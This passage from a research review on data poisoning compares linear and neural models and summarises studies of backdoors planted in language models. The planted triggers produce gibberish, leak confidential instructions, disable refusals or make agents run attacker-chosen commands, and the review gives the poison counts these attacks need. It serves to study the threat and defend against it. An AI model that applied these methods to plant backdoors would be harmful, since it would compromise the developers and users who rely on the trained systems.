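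Another possible reason is that strong attacks on networks are hard to find. Some older methods rely on the victim's loss having a single minimum that training reliably reaches, which is true of logistic regression but not of neural networks. One such method lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.79 points, as much as the 2022 attack did, but lowered the small network's by only 0.22 and the convolutional network's by 0.06. Lu and colleagues' attack did much better against the networks, which suggests that part of their apparent robustness came from weak attacks.

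Their own attack was not optimal either, since taking 20 attack steps for each of the victim's training steps increased the loss in accuracy to 3.06 points for logistic regression and 1.71 for the small network. This required ten times as much computation. The poisoned images for the networks looked almost the same as clean digits, while those for logistic regression were visibly distorted. The researchers suggest that the attacking network may be too limited to produce very strong poison against other networks.

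They also trained each model on poison built for the others. The table shows how many points each model lost.

| Poison built against | Logistic regression | Small network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Small network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison built against the convolutional network hurt logistic regression more than poison built for logistic regression itself, so the attack had missed better poison for logistic regression too. When all three models trained on the images poisoned against the convolutional network, logistic regression again lost the most accuracy. But poison built against the small network barely affected logistic regression, so the ranking depends partly on which model the attacker targets.

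All three models were trained on the same 42,000 images, so the size of the training set can't explain the difference between them. It does matter when comparing studies. When Lu and colleagues kept the budget at 3 percent and varied the number of images of the digits 1 and 7, two older attacks became less effective as the training set grew. Earlier tests of Back-gradient used only 1,000 training images, and its effect on the full dataset was much weaker. A larger training set also gives the attacker more poisoned images to optimize, so this result could reflect a harder search as well as a more robust model.

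A network's learned features may protect it too. Suya and colleagues took networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, removed their last layers and used the rest to convert photographs of trucks and ships into features. They then poisoned a linear classifier trained on those features. Features from deeper networks that had trained for longer separated the two classes better, and poisoning raised the error less. The rise in error had a correlation of −0.98 with both the ratio of separation to spread and the ratio of separation to range.

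Every classifier in that experiment was linear in its features, so good features can make a linear learner more robust without changing how it learns. This could partly explain why networks resist poison, since their last layer is usually a linear classifier. However, the poison in this experiment couldn't affect the earlier layers, whereas it can when a network trains from scratch. The two ratios also did not explain a comparison between architectures. ResNet-18 separated the CIFAR-10 classes better than a simple convolutional network separated the MNIST digits, but 3 percent poison raised ResNet-18's error by 13.7 points and the simple network's by only 9.6.

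### Stronger attacks with the same budget

Those two increases come from Gradient Canceling, an attack published by Lu and colleagues in 2023 that steers training towards a chosen corrupted model. With 3 percent poison, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about two and a half times as much as the 2022 attack had, and that of the convolutional network on MNIST by more than eight times as much. Small fractions of poison therefore did far more damage to the same kinds of neural network, on the same images, once the attack improved.

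With a poisoning ratio of 0.8 percent, or about 336 images, the 2023 attack lowered accuracy by 8.25 points for logistic regression, 2.25 for the small network and 2.77 for the convolutional network. Each drop was larger than the one the 2022 attack caused with almost four times as many poisoned images.

Clipping the poison to the range of the clean images reduced the accuracy losses at 3 percent poisoning to 11.28 points for logistic regression, 3.25 for the small network and 5.87 for the convolutional network. These losses are still two to five times as large as those from the 2022 attack.

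The linear model still lost the most accuracy, though it also had the most damaging target. The order of the two neural networks changed. In 2022 the convolutional network had lost less accuracy than the small network, and Lu and colleagues had described it as more robust. Under the stronger attack it lost more, with or without clipping. The size of the gap between linear and neural classifiers could also change as attacks improve.

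At a 3 percent poison ratio, the stronger attack lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a deep network, on the CIFAR-10 test images by almost 14 points, to about 81 percent. That loss is well above the poison ratio, which Suya and colleagues use as the standard for an effective attack, but less than half of what linear classifiers lost on the Enron data.

### Adding images or altering existing ones

Some methods seem to ruin a deep network completely, but they alter the training images instead of adding new ones. People can use them to protect their photographs from unauthorized training, which is why researchers call the altered images *unlearnable examples*. One method, error-minimizing noise, slightly changes each image in a way that is closely linked to its label. The network learns to recognize these changes instead of the objects, so it performs badly on ordinary images.

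Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images altered with either error-minimizing noise or a simplified version of their own 2022 attack. When they altered every training image, accuracy fell from 94.95 percent to 19.93 percent with error-minimizing noise and to 16.65 percent with their own method. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10 percent. When they altered 80 percent of the images, accuracy was still about 86 percent with either method, presumably because the network could still learn to recognize the objects from the unaltered images.

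Almost all of the damage therefore depends on leaving no clean images, which an attacker who can only add data can't do. Adding images with error-minimizing noise to the clean training set at a ratio of 3 percent lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.19 points. Altering 20 percent of the existing images lowered it by at most 1.7 points, less than a third of the drop when the 2022 attack added 3 percent optimized poison.

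## Targeted errors and backdoors: proofs and experiments with very few points

Lu and colleagues added hundreds of poisoned images to a training set of 42,000 to lower a digit classifier's accuracy by a few percentage points. An attacker who wants the model to misclassify one chosen image, or to fail only when a trigger is present, can sometimes succeed with a single training example, whether the model is linear or a neural network.

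### Why a narrow goal takes fewer points

Suppose a dosing model sorts 1,000 patients into 100 groups of ten similar patients. All ten patients in a group need the same dose, high or low, and the model gives each new patient whichever dose is more common in their group. An attacker who wants wrong doses in half of the groups has to outvote the real patients in 50 groups, which takes 11 false patients per group, 550 in total, or 35 percent of the poisoned training set. An attacker who wants a wrong dose for one particular patient needs only 11 false patients in that patient's group, or 1.1 percent. If that group contained only one real patient, two false ones would be enough, and if it contained none, one would be enough.

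With 100,000 patients in the same 100 groups, the chosen patient's group holds 1,000 real patients, so the attacker needs 1,001 false ones, still about 1 percent. If the group is empty, the attacker still needs only one. It therefore makes more sense to measure poison as a percentage when clean data counteract it and as a count when they don't. A backdoor attacker picks a trigger that no clean record contains, so the attack in effect targets an empty group.

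A linear model has no separate groups, but it can have a feature that no clean record uses. Suppose no real patient has a certain medicine code. The attacker adds one false patient with a 1 for that code, a 0 for every other feature, and a dose of 1, the top of the scale. Ridge regression minimizes the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of squared weights. If the model has no constant, the code's weight v affects only (1 − v)² + λv², which is smallest at

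v = 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.1, v is 0.91. Real patients have a 0 for the code, so their predictions stay exactly the same, but the model adds 0.91 to the dose of any later patient who has the code. The number of real patients doesn't appear in the formula, so one false record has the same effect among a thousand as among a million.

The result depends on how the defender sets the penalty. If training minimizes the average squared error instead of the sum, the same λ gives a penalty n + 1 times as strong, where n is the number of real patients. With 1,000 real patients, v falls to about 0.01 and the false record has almost no effect.

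*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) showed that a backdoor requires this kind of unused capacity in the model, and that linear models can have it too. Its guarantee still involved many poisoned points, roughly 6,000 (ignoring constant factors) for 57 features and a trigger that fails 1 percent of the time.

### A proof that one point is enough

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) reduced that number to one in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, proving that a single poisoned point can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier or linear regression model with probability close to 1. A later revision extends the proof to ReLU networks, a common type of neural network in which each unit outputs its summed input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

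Each training example can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. The proof uses the fact that, when there are many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given arrow. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, which have 784 features, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and an image is typically about 0.04, where 0 means exactly perpendicular. Among 1,000 such images, the largest cosine stays below about 0.16 with 99 percent probability. The clean data therefore have little influence on what the model learns about that direction.

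For a linear support vector machine, training minimizes

½ × (sum of squared weights) + C × (sum of hinge losses)

An example that the model doesn't yet classify with enough confidence pulls the weights towards its own correct side. Suppose the n clean examples have a length of at most R, and their cosines with the poisoned point are all below τ. Along the poisoned point's direction, each clean example can then pull against it with a strength of at most τR, so together they can pull with at most nτR. The poisoned point pulls with a strength equal to its own length r. It wins if r exceeds nτR by enough to overcome the penalty on large weights as well, which gives the condition in the theorem:

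r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

Training then can't end until the model confidently assigns the poisoned point to the attacker's class. The trained model has enough weight along the poisoned direction that it also assigns the attacker's label to any input with a large enough component in that direction.

The attacker doesn't need to see any of the training records, whereas earlier proofs for a single point assumed that the attacker knew all of them. The theorem does assume that the attacker knows the type of model, the learning algorithm, the number of training records, the penalty setting, the length of the longest clean record and a limit on the model's outputs. The original version of the paper required an estimate of how far the clean data extend along the chosen direction. The revision avoids this by choosing the direction at random.

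For linear models, Peinemann and colleagues also prove that the poison leaves every prediction on ordinary data unchanged if the clean data have no component in the poisoned direction. If the clean data have some component in that direction, the proof gives only an upper limit on the expected harm.

### The size of the point

One poisoned point is enough for a dataset of any size, but the length it needs to guarantee success grows with the dataset. For 1,000 images with 784 features, τ is about 0.16, so the guarantee requires a poisoned point about 160 times as long as the longest clean image. For 50,000 colour images with 3,072 features, the factor is about 4,700.

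If the permitted range rules out such points, the attacker can try adding several shorter ones. The same argument works for k identical points no longer than the longest clean example if k exceeds nτ, so the guarantee again requires a percentage of the training set. For the 1,000 small images, this is about 160 poisoned points, or 14 percent.

These amounts are sufficient, but probably far more than an attacker needs. The proof covers the worst case, in which every clean example opposes the poison as strongly as it can. Real examples point in different directions, so much of their pull cancels out.

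### Tests of the one-point attack

The original version of the paper tested the attack on linear models, using half of each dataset for training. The table gives averages over five random splits for three of the datasets: Spambase (emails), Phishing (websites) and Parkinsons (voice recordings used to predict patients' motor impairment). The last two columns measure how well the predictions for test records containing the trigger match what the attacker wants.

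| Dataset and measure | Clean data, no poison | Clean data, one poisoned record | Triggered data, no poison | Triggered data, one poisoned record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, accuracy | 82.89% | 81.81% | 18.33% | 100% |
| Phishing, accuracy | 92.47% | 92.37% | 0.02% | 100% |
| Parkinsons, MSE | 0.165 | 0.166 | 3.852 | 0.000 |

One record is about 0.05 percent of the Spambase training set and 0.02 percent of the Phishing set. It lowered the spam filter's ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point and barely changed that of the other two models.

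The revision covers seven datasets and includes ReLU networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of forest records. Peinemann and colleagues used one poisoned point throughout, so the tests don't show how success changes with the number of points. The training sets had 1,000 to 50,000 examples, so the poison fraction ranged from 0.1 percent down to 0.002 percent. On the classification tasks, the poisoned models gave every triggered test example the attacker's label. In regression, hitting an exact value was harder, and the attacker did worse when unable to query the trained model.

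The attack also worked with much shorter poisoned points than the proof requires. On Spambase, CIFAR-10 and Parkinsons, the poisoned point was at most as long as the longest clean example. It could still have looked unusual, because an example of ordinary length can have an unusual combination of values. On CIFAR-10, the trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image. An input that large probably has pixel values outside the valid range.

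The researchers did not study whether the attack can evade backdoor detection and leave this question to future work. They expect detection to be harder for text and video, where plausible examples vary widely. For a small table of medical records with limits on every field, a check for extreme values might stop the attack.

The proof for networks is also limited, as it applies only to networks without constant terms. Peinemann and colleagues consider it most relevant to very wide networks, whose weights barely move during training. These networks behave much like linear models, so the proof is most relevant to the networks that differ least from linear models.

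An attacker can therefore compromise a linear learner, like a neural network, by poisoning a fraction 1/n of the training data. Backdoor studies use very little poison at least partly because of the attacker's goal, so comparing their amounts with the 20 percent used to cause overall damage to linear regression shows little about the effect of linearity.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

When clean data do contradict the poison, the amount an attacker needs should depend on how much evidence those data provide. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that no defence can tolerate more than a constant times N/n poisoned examples, where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to classify a given input correctly. In their setting, the attacker knows how the clean data are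 distributed and can remove examples as well as add them.

A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 correct records, 100 for each of 100 genetic profiles. Each profile needs either a high or a low dose, and one profile's dose doesn't help predict another's. A learner therefore has to guess the dose for a chosen profile unless it has seen a record of that profile. It needs about 160 randomly drawn records (n) to get the chosen profile right 90 percent of the time, so N/n is about 62.

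The attacker changes the dose in 50 of the 100 records for that profile. High and low doses are then equally common, so no learner can do better than guess. Wang and colleagues count a changed record as one removal and one insertion, so the attack size is 100, which is of the same order as 62. The changed records are 0.5 percent of the dataset. If the hospital had ten times as many records, the attacker would have to change ten times as many, which is still 0.5 percent.

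The conjecture concerns the best possible defence, and a model trained in the usual way may fail with far less poison. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier result that a defence exists if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the dataset. Souly and colleagues found a backdoor in language models that needs only a fixed number of examples, which is consistent with that result because their models had no such defence.

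*Deep Partition Aggregation* is a defence that comes close to the conjectured limit. It splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. Each added or removed example affects only one model. If 50,000 examples are split into 250 parts and the correct class wins by 200 votes to 50, up to 74 additions or removals can't change the result. If each model needs less data, the defender can make more parts and tolerate more poison. Wang and colleagues used altered copies of the training images to make the individual models more data-efficient, without switching between linear and nonlinear models. This roughly doubled the amount of poison that the defence provably withstands on CIFAR-10, and more than tripled it on a set of traffic signs.

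The conjecture itself remains unproved in general. The paper gives proofs for three idealised problems:

- Each class forms a perfect cluster, and the learner only has to match clusters to labels.
- Every input has its own unrelated label, as in the example with 100 profiles.
- Each class follows a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction.

The third proof seems to leave a gap, because it gives a minimum for n but no maximum, and a learner may need far more than the minimum when two answers are nearly tied. Suppose, in a simpler case, that 51 percent of the clean records for a profile have a high dose and 49 percent a low one. Identifying the majority reliably takes about 10,000 records, so N/n would be one record in 10,000. But the attacker has to change one record in 100 to create a tie. Taken literally, the conjecture makes the defender's position look worse than it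 is.

Suya and colleagues also object that n is usually unknown for a real task, and that the conjecture can overestimate attackers who can only add data and want to cause overall damage.

### A proved limit for targeted attacks

Hanneke, Mahmoody and Karbasi (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved a related result for an attacker who can replace a fraction η of the training examples. The attacker knows the test case and can choose the poison to suit it. If some rule in the learner's class of rules is always correct, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee is of the order of

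(VC dimension) × η

The *VC dimension* measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of points that the rules can split into two groups in every possible way. For a linear classifier with d features and a constant, it is d + 1.

With 57 features and 0.1 percent poison, this gives an error of about 5.8 percent, up to a constant factor. If the attacker must choose one set of poison for all test cases, Kearns and Li's bound is about 0.1 percent for the same amount of poison, regardless of the number of features. Poison is therefore far more damaging when the attacker chooses it separately for each test case, especially in models with many features.

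The formula gives worse results for more flexible models, meaning those with a higher VC dimension, whether or not they are linear. A rule that marks all numbers within one interval as positive is nonlinear but has a VC dimension of only 2, while a linear classifier with 10,000 features has a VC dimension of 10,001. Large neural networks usually have a very high VC dimension, but the formula describes the worst possible data, and real data may be much easier to protect.

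If no rule in the class is always correct, the limit is less favourable. Hanneke and colleagues showed that an attacker can force any learner that doesn't use randomness to make at least twice the best achievable error. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) found that randomized learners can keep the additional error to the order of the square root of the product of the VC dimension and η. In the same example, that is about 24 percent, again up to a constant.

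### One photograph among 1,801

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with a single poisoned image in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). They studied *transfer learning*, in which a developer retrains part of a network that someone else has trained, for a new task. They used the InceptionV3 network to turn each photograph into 2,048 features, and retrained only the network's last layer to distinguish dogs from fish.

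The training set had 1,800 clean photographs and one poisoned photograph (0.056 percent). The poisoned photograph had the correct label and looked normal to a person, but the network gave it almost the same features as the target, the photograph the attacker wanted misclassified. The researchers ran the attack on 1,099 different targets, and it succeeded every time. Accuracy on other photographs, which was 99.5 percent before the attack, fell by 0.2 points on average and by 0.4 points at most. When Suya and colleagues instead tried to raise the overall error of classifiers of dog and fish photographs, 3 percent poison raised it by about 9 points.

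The only part trained on the poison was a linear classifier, although the title refers to neural networks. The classifier had 2,048 weights for 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the perfect success rate to this and don't expect the same rate on every transfer learning task.

The attack was harder when the whole network trained on the poison, which the researchers tested with a smaller network on CIFAR-10. A single poisoned image failed because the network adjusted its earlier layers until it no longer represented that image as similar to the target. About 50 poisoned images, equal to 0.1 percent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, succeeded in about 60 percent of trials with birds as targets and dogs as the false class. With aircraft as targets and frogs as the false class, 50 images worked for 53 percent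 of randomly chosen targets and 70 percent of the targets that the network was already least sure about. Targets in the second group are unusual, so the training set has few similar clean images to counteract the poison.

In these two experiments, the linear learner needed one poisoned image and the nonlinear one needed 50. The photographs, the network and the number of classes also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linearity. But if linear models were generally harder to poison, we would expect the opposite result.

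Later attacks made networks look less robust. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) reported the first successful attack with correctly labelled images on deep networks trained from scratch. According to the paper, the developers of an older method had concluded in 2017 that neural networks resist poisoning better than other learners, because their method failed on deep networks.

### A hundred examples in instruction tuning

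Language models can learn to follow requests through *instruction tuning*, a second round of training on many tasks written as instructions. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues tested whether a few poisoned examples could make a model treat any text that mentions a chosen name as positive. They trained on ten datasets with about 500 examples each and added 20 to 400 poisoned examples. They then used thirteen tasks not used in training to measure how often the model labelled negative texts containing the name as positive.

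With 100 wrongly labelled examples, a model with 3 billion parameters mislabelled 92.8 percent of these texts. With correctly labelled examples, the rate was 55.6 percent for 100 examples, 71.6 percent for 200 and 77.6 percent for 400. The poisoning didn't harm ordinary accuracy.

A hundred examples make up about 2 percent of this training set, and the 400 correctly labelled examples about 7 percent. These fractions are similar to those in the regression experiments and far larger than one photograph in 1,801. The experiment varied the number of poisoned examples but not the amount of clean data, so it can't show whether the count or the percentage determines success.

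Wan and colleagues chose their poisoned examples using a formula for a linear classifier that counts words and short phrases. The examples still worked on large neural networks, so a linear approximation can be good enough to attack a nonlinear model.

Larger models were easier to poison in this experiment. With 100 correctly labelled examples, a 770-million-parameter model mislabelled only 24.8 percent of the texts. But larger models were more resistant when the researchers tried to make them fail at every kind of task whenever the name appeared. The average score fell by 36.9 points for the 770-million-parameter model and by 25 points for an 11-billion-parameter model.

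How the poison was distributed mattered as much as how much there was. In the attack on every kind of task, the researchers spread 756 poisoned examples over different numbers of training tasks. When all the examples were in two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points when the name appeared, only slightly more than the 8.1 points for a model without poison. When they were spread over 36 tasks, scores fell by 42.9 to 46 points.

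## Language model pre-training: a percentage or a fixed number

Wan and colleagues' experiment did not show whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed percentage. The distinction matters more in *pre-training*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. Larger datasets are harder to poison if the attacker needs a fixed percentage of that text, but they give no protection if the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents.

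### One percentage, one dataset size

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) set the amount of poisoned data as a percentage, letting the attacker control 0.1 percent of the training tokens. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean data, using supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and direct preference optimization (training the model to prefer the better of two answers).

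Three of the four attacks were backdoors, meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions, or comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained a trigger. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to change the model's answers for all users, for example by making it say that California is larger than Texas. All except the harmful-request attack still had a measurable effect after the chatbot training. The gibberish attack was the strongest, working on up to 100 percent of prompts that contained the trigger.

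The researchers then reduced the share of poisoned data for the gibberish attack in tenfold steps. The attack worked about as well at 0.01 percent as at 0.1 percent, and it still clearly worked at 0.001 percent, but not at 0.0001 percent.

Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001 percent always meant one million poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore can't show whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the tokens or a fixed number of them.

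### The same documents in 20 times as much text

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their percentage by keeping the number fixed while the dataset grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget, so the largest model was trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the standard amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained every combination three times, which made 72 models.

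Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the *perplexity* of the continuations. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly broken.

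Poisoning with 100 documents never worked, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 500 documents, the backdoor appeared at about the same stage of training in all models.

The fraction of poisoned tokens is

f = pL / T

where p is the number of poisoned documents, L their average length in tokens and T the number of training tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter, T grows in proportion to the model, and f shrinks in the same proportion if p stays fixed. The last two columns of the table show how many documents an attacker would need to keep the fraction constant instead.

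| Parameters | Training tokens | Fraction with 250 documents | Documents for 0.0035% | Documents for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 | 155,000 |

The fraction of poisoned tokens alone can't determine whether an attack succeeds. An attack with 100 poisoned documents failed on the smallest model, where they made up 0.0014 percent of the tokens in its standard dataset. The largest model was successfully attacked with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016 percent of its dataset's tokens, a fraction almost nine times smaller.

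Model size could still explain this. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, which might happen to offset the dilution of the poison in their larger training sets. The runs with half and twice the standard data help to rule this out, because they vary the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size, and a given number of poisoned documents worked about equally well throughout. But fourfold is a much narrower range than 22-fold, and these runs cover only the two smaller models.

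Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with an attacker needing a fixed amount of poison. Their gibberish attack had no clear effect with 100,000 poisoned tokens but worked with one million. Souly and colleagues' attack needed between 168,000 and 420,000, which is within that range. The results agree only roughly, because the studies used different documents and measured success at different stages of training.

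### What the count depends on

A fixed count makes sense given how pre-training works. A model usually trains on each document once, and the resulting change to its weights depends on the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the other documents in the same batch, but not directly on how many documents come before or after. More clean text can weaken a backdoor only by overwriting it, which is unlikely if that text doesn't contain the trigger.

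Souly and colleagues tested this more closely by resuming the training of Pythia, an open-source model with 6.9 billion parameters. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the added training data from 0.1 to 5 percent. The attack had similar success rates in models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, regardless of the share.

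The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. When batches contained only poisoned examples, the backdoor worked well after about four batches. With 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples but only four updates to the weights. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour, which would explain why fewer poisoned examples are enough when they are spread over more batches. About four batches were enough whether the model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches.

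The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, on 1,000 examples to switch to German, an 80 percent success rate took about 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest, which was one-sixteenth as high. A count such as 250 therefore applies to a particular behaviour and training procedure, but the researchers found that it hardly changes with the amount of clean data.

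### Fine-tuning with 100 times as much clean data

The researchers also poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot released by Meta, so that the model complied with harmful requests that contained a trigger. As they increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the percentage.

To summarize the results, they had a program search for a simple formula that fits them. With n training examples, of which p are poisoned, the formula for Llama is

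success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

According to this formula, a success rate of 50 percent takes about 17 poisoned examples (1.7 percent of n) when n is 1,000 and about 20 (0.02 percent) when n is 100,000. The count needed grows very slowly, like the logarithm of the logarithm of n.

The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well. The formula for GPT-3.5-turbo gives some reason for caution because it implies that 32 to 37 poisoned examples are enough for 80 percent success at switching to German, while the paper describes the same experiments as needing 50 to 90.

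The clean data in the Llama experiment also made a fixed count more likely. For every poisoned example, the dataset included one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The rest of the dataset, which grew a hundredfold, consisted of harmless requests. Most of the added data therefore gave the model no examples of how to answer a harmful request. If the number of refusals had also grown a hundredfold, the attacker might have needed more poisoned examples.

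### When a percentage would be the right unit

As in the dosing example with 100 groups of patients, the right unit depends on whether clean data contradict the poison. One formula covers both cases. Suppose an attacker needs p₀ poisoned documents when no clean text opposes them. Suppose also that a share s of the n clean documents shows the correct response in the situation the attacker cares about, and that it takes c poisoned documents to offset each of these. The attacker then needs

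p = p₀ + c × s × n

For a trigger that nobody else uses, s is zero. If s is above zero, the second term eventually dominates as the dataset grows.

If p₀ = 250, c = 1 and a situation occurs in one clean document in a million, the attacker needs 260 poisoned documents when there are 10 million clean ones, 1,250 when there are a billion, and 100,250 when there are 100 billion. The requirement looks like a fixed count in the smallest dataset, but in the largest it is almost exactly one in a million. An experiment on small datasets could therefore suggest that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, even if it needs a fixed percentage of a large dataset. Real training isn't this additive, so the numbers are only illustrative.

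For Zhang and colleagues' attack on factual beliefs, s is probably above zero, because many web pages give the areas of Texas and California, and a larger dataset contains more of them. The experiment used only one dataset size, so it doesn't show whether the amount of poison has to grow at the same rate.

For backdoors, s may be zero even when the poison doesn't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues cite *Winter Soldier* (2025), in which Bouaziz and colleagues optimized training text so that a model learned a response to a secret prompt that never appeared in the data. A developer can't find or count such documents by searching for the trigger.

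### Harmless behaviours and later training

The behaviours that Souly and colleagues planted in pre-training, writing gibberish or switching to German after a trigger phrase, would be a nuisance but do little harm. The researchers chose them because they could measure them during pre-training. A backdoor that disables refusals could not be detected until after safety training, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse harmful requests continues a harmful text with or without the trigger. The researchers don't determine whether more complex behaviours need more poison.

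They also say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training. Further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. To simulate safety training, they trained the poisoned models on examples of German questions answered in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 examples greatly reduced the attack's success rate, and at least 100 brought it below 30 percent. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero.

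This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the gibberish backdoor survived. One possible reason is that the simulated safety training taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour, while general chatbot training is unrelated to a gibberish trigger. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples that counter it so exactly. But safety training does directly oppose compliance with harmful requests, and the backdoor that produced such compliance was the only one that did not survive in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

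### A backdoor that needs more than 250 documents

A more dangerous behaviour seems to need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They then turned the models into *agents*, programs that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor makes the agent run a command the attacker chose. All training after pre-training used clean data.

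With 0.1 percent poison, the backdoor survived in the larger models. Its success depended heavily on the type of trigger, how the researchers wrote the poison and the size of the model. In the most successful version, the smallest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13 percent of prompts, and the largest did so on 93 percent. When the researchers wrote the poison differently but kept the same trigger and fraction of poison, the largest model's rate was only 3 percent.

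For a harder type of trigger, the researchers also tried smaller amounts of poison in the largest model. The attack worked on 20 percent of prompts when 0.1 percent of the training data was poisoned, but on only 1.4 percent of prompts when 0.0005 percent was. The smallest amount was 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, though the total number of tokens was similar. The low figures are imprecise, because each result comes from a single training run and an intermediate amount did slightly worse than the smallest.

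These results limit how far the figure of 250 applies, but they don't contradict the view that an attacker needs a fixed number of documents rather than a percentage. Like Zhang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues used a single dataset size, so lowering the percentage also lowered the number of documents, and either could explain the drop in success.

Model size matters for the comparison with Souly and colleagues because larger models may learn backdoors more easily from the same data. If they do, a fixed number of poisoned documents could still be enough at larger scales, even if clean text diluted the poison somewhat. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect of model size when the attack trained models to repeat confidential instructions, but no clear pattern for their other attacks.

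### Measuring the damage to ordinary text

Halder and colleagues studied overall damage instead. They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, each alongside a clean model of the same design with the same training schedule. They then compared how well the two predicted clean text. Their measure is the relative rise in perplexity:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

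If poisoning raises the perplexity from 20 to 21, Δ is 5 percent.

The poison was similar to that used in backdoor research. Each poisoned sequence was a short conversation in which a trigger led to random characters or, in a separate set of runs, to a French translation of English text. For the main measurement, the researchers tested the models on clean text, without the trigger. They set the amount of poison as a ratio of poisoned to clean tokens and converted it to a fraction.

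The results approximately follow a power law,

Δ ≈ C × fᵃ

where f is the poison fraction and C and a are constants fitted to each model at each stage of training. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage disappears as the attacker uses less poison. If f falls by a factor of 100, the damage falls by a factor of 10,000 when a is 2, by 100 when a is 1, and by only 10 when a is 0.5. A low exponent therefore means that small amounts of poison do a relatively large share of the damage.

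The fitted exponents are not whole numbers, and they change during training. Halder and colleagues describe them as starting near 1, then falling towards zero in smaller models and rising above 1 in larger ones. At the end of the planned training, both a and C were higher for larger models. Longer training may explain part of this trend, because the largest model is listed with 39.9 billion tokens, twice the number that the study's formula gives for its size.

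### Why smooth models give an exponent of 2

The measured exponents are surprising because a standard argument predicts 2. Halder and colleagues prove this for any model whose loss is a sufficiently smooth function of its weights. With one weight, the argument takes a few lines. Near the best clean weight w₀, the clean loss is approximately

½h(w − w₀)²

plus a constant, where h is the curvature. If the poison's loss has slope g at w₀, a fraction f of poison adds a pull of about fg. Training settles where this pull balances the clean one, at a distance of fg/h from w₀. Putting this distance into the clean loss gives an increase of

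f²g² / 2h

The weight moves in proportion to f, but the clean loss is flat at its lowest point, so the damage grows with f². The line with one weight behaved the same way when there was little poison. The general proof replaces h with the curvatures in all directions and gives the same exponent.

The proof assumes that the clean model exactly minimizes the clean test loss. If training stops before that point, the loss still has a slope there, so a small shift changes the loss in proportion to f. That can explain an exponent of 1. Halder and colleagues argue that a model has to break the smoothness assumption in some other way to explain exponents that aren't whole numbers.

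### A linear model with other exponents

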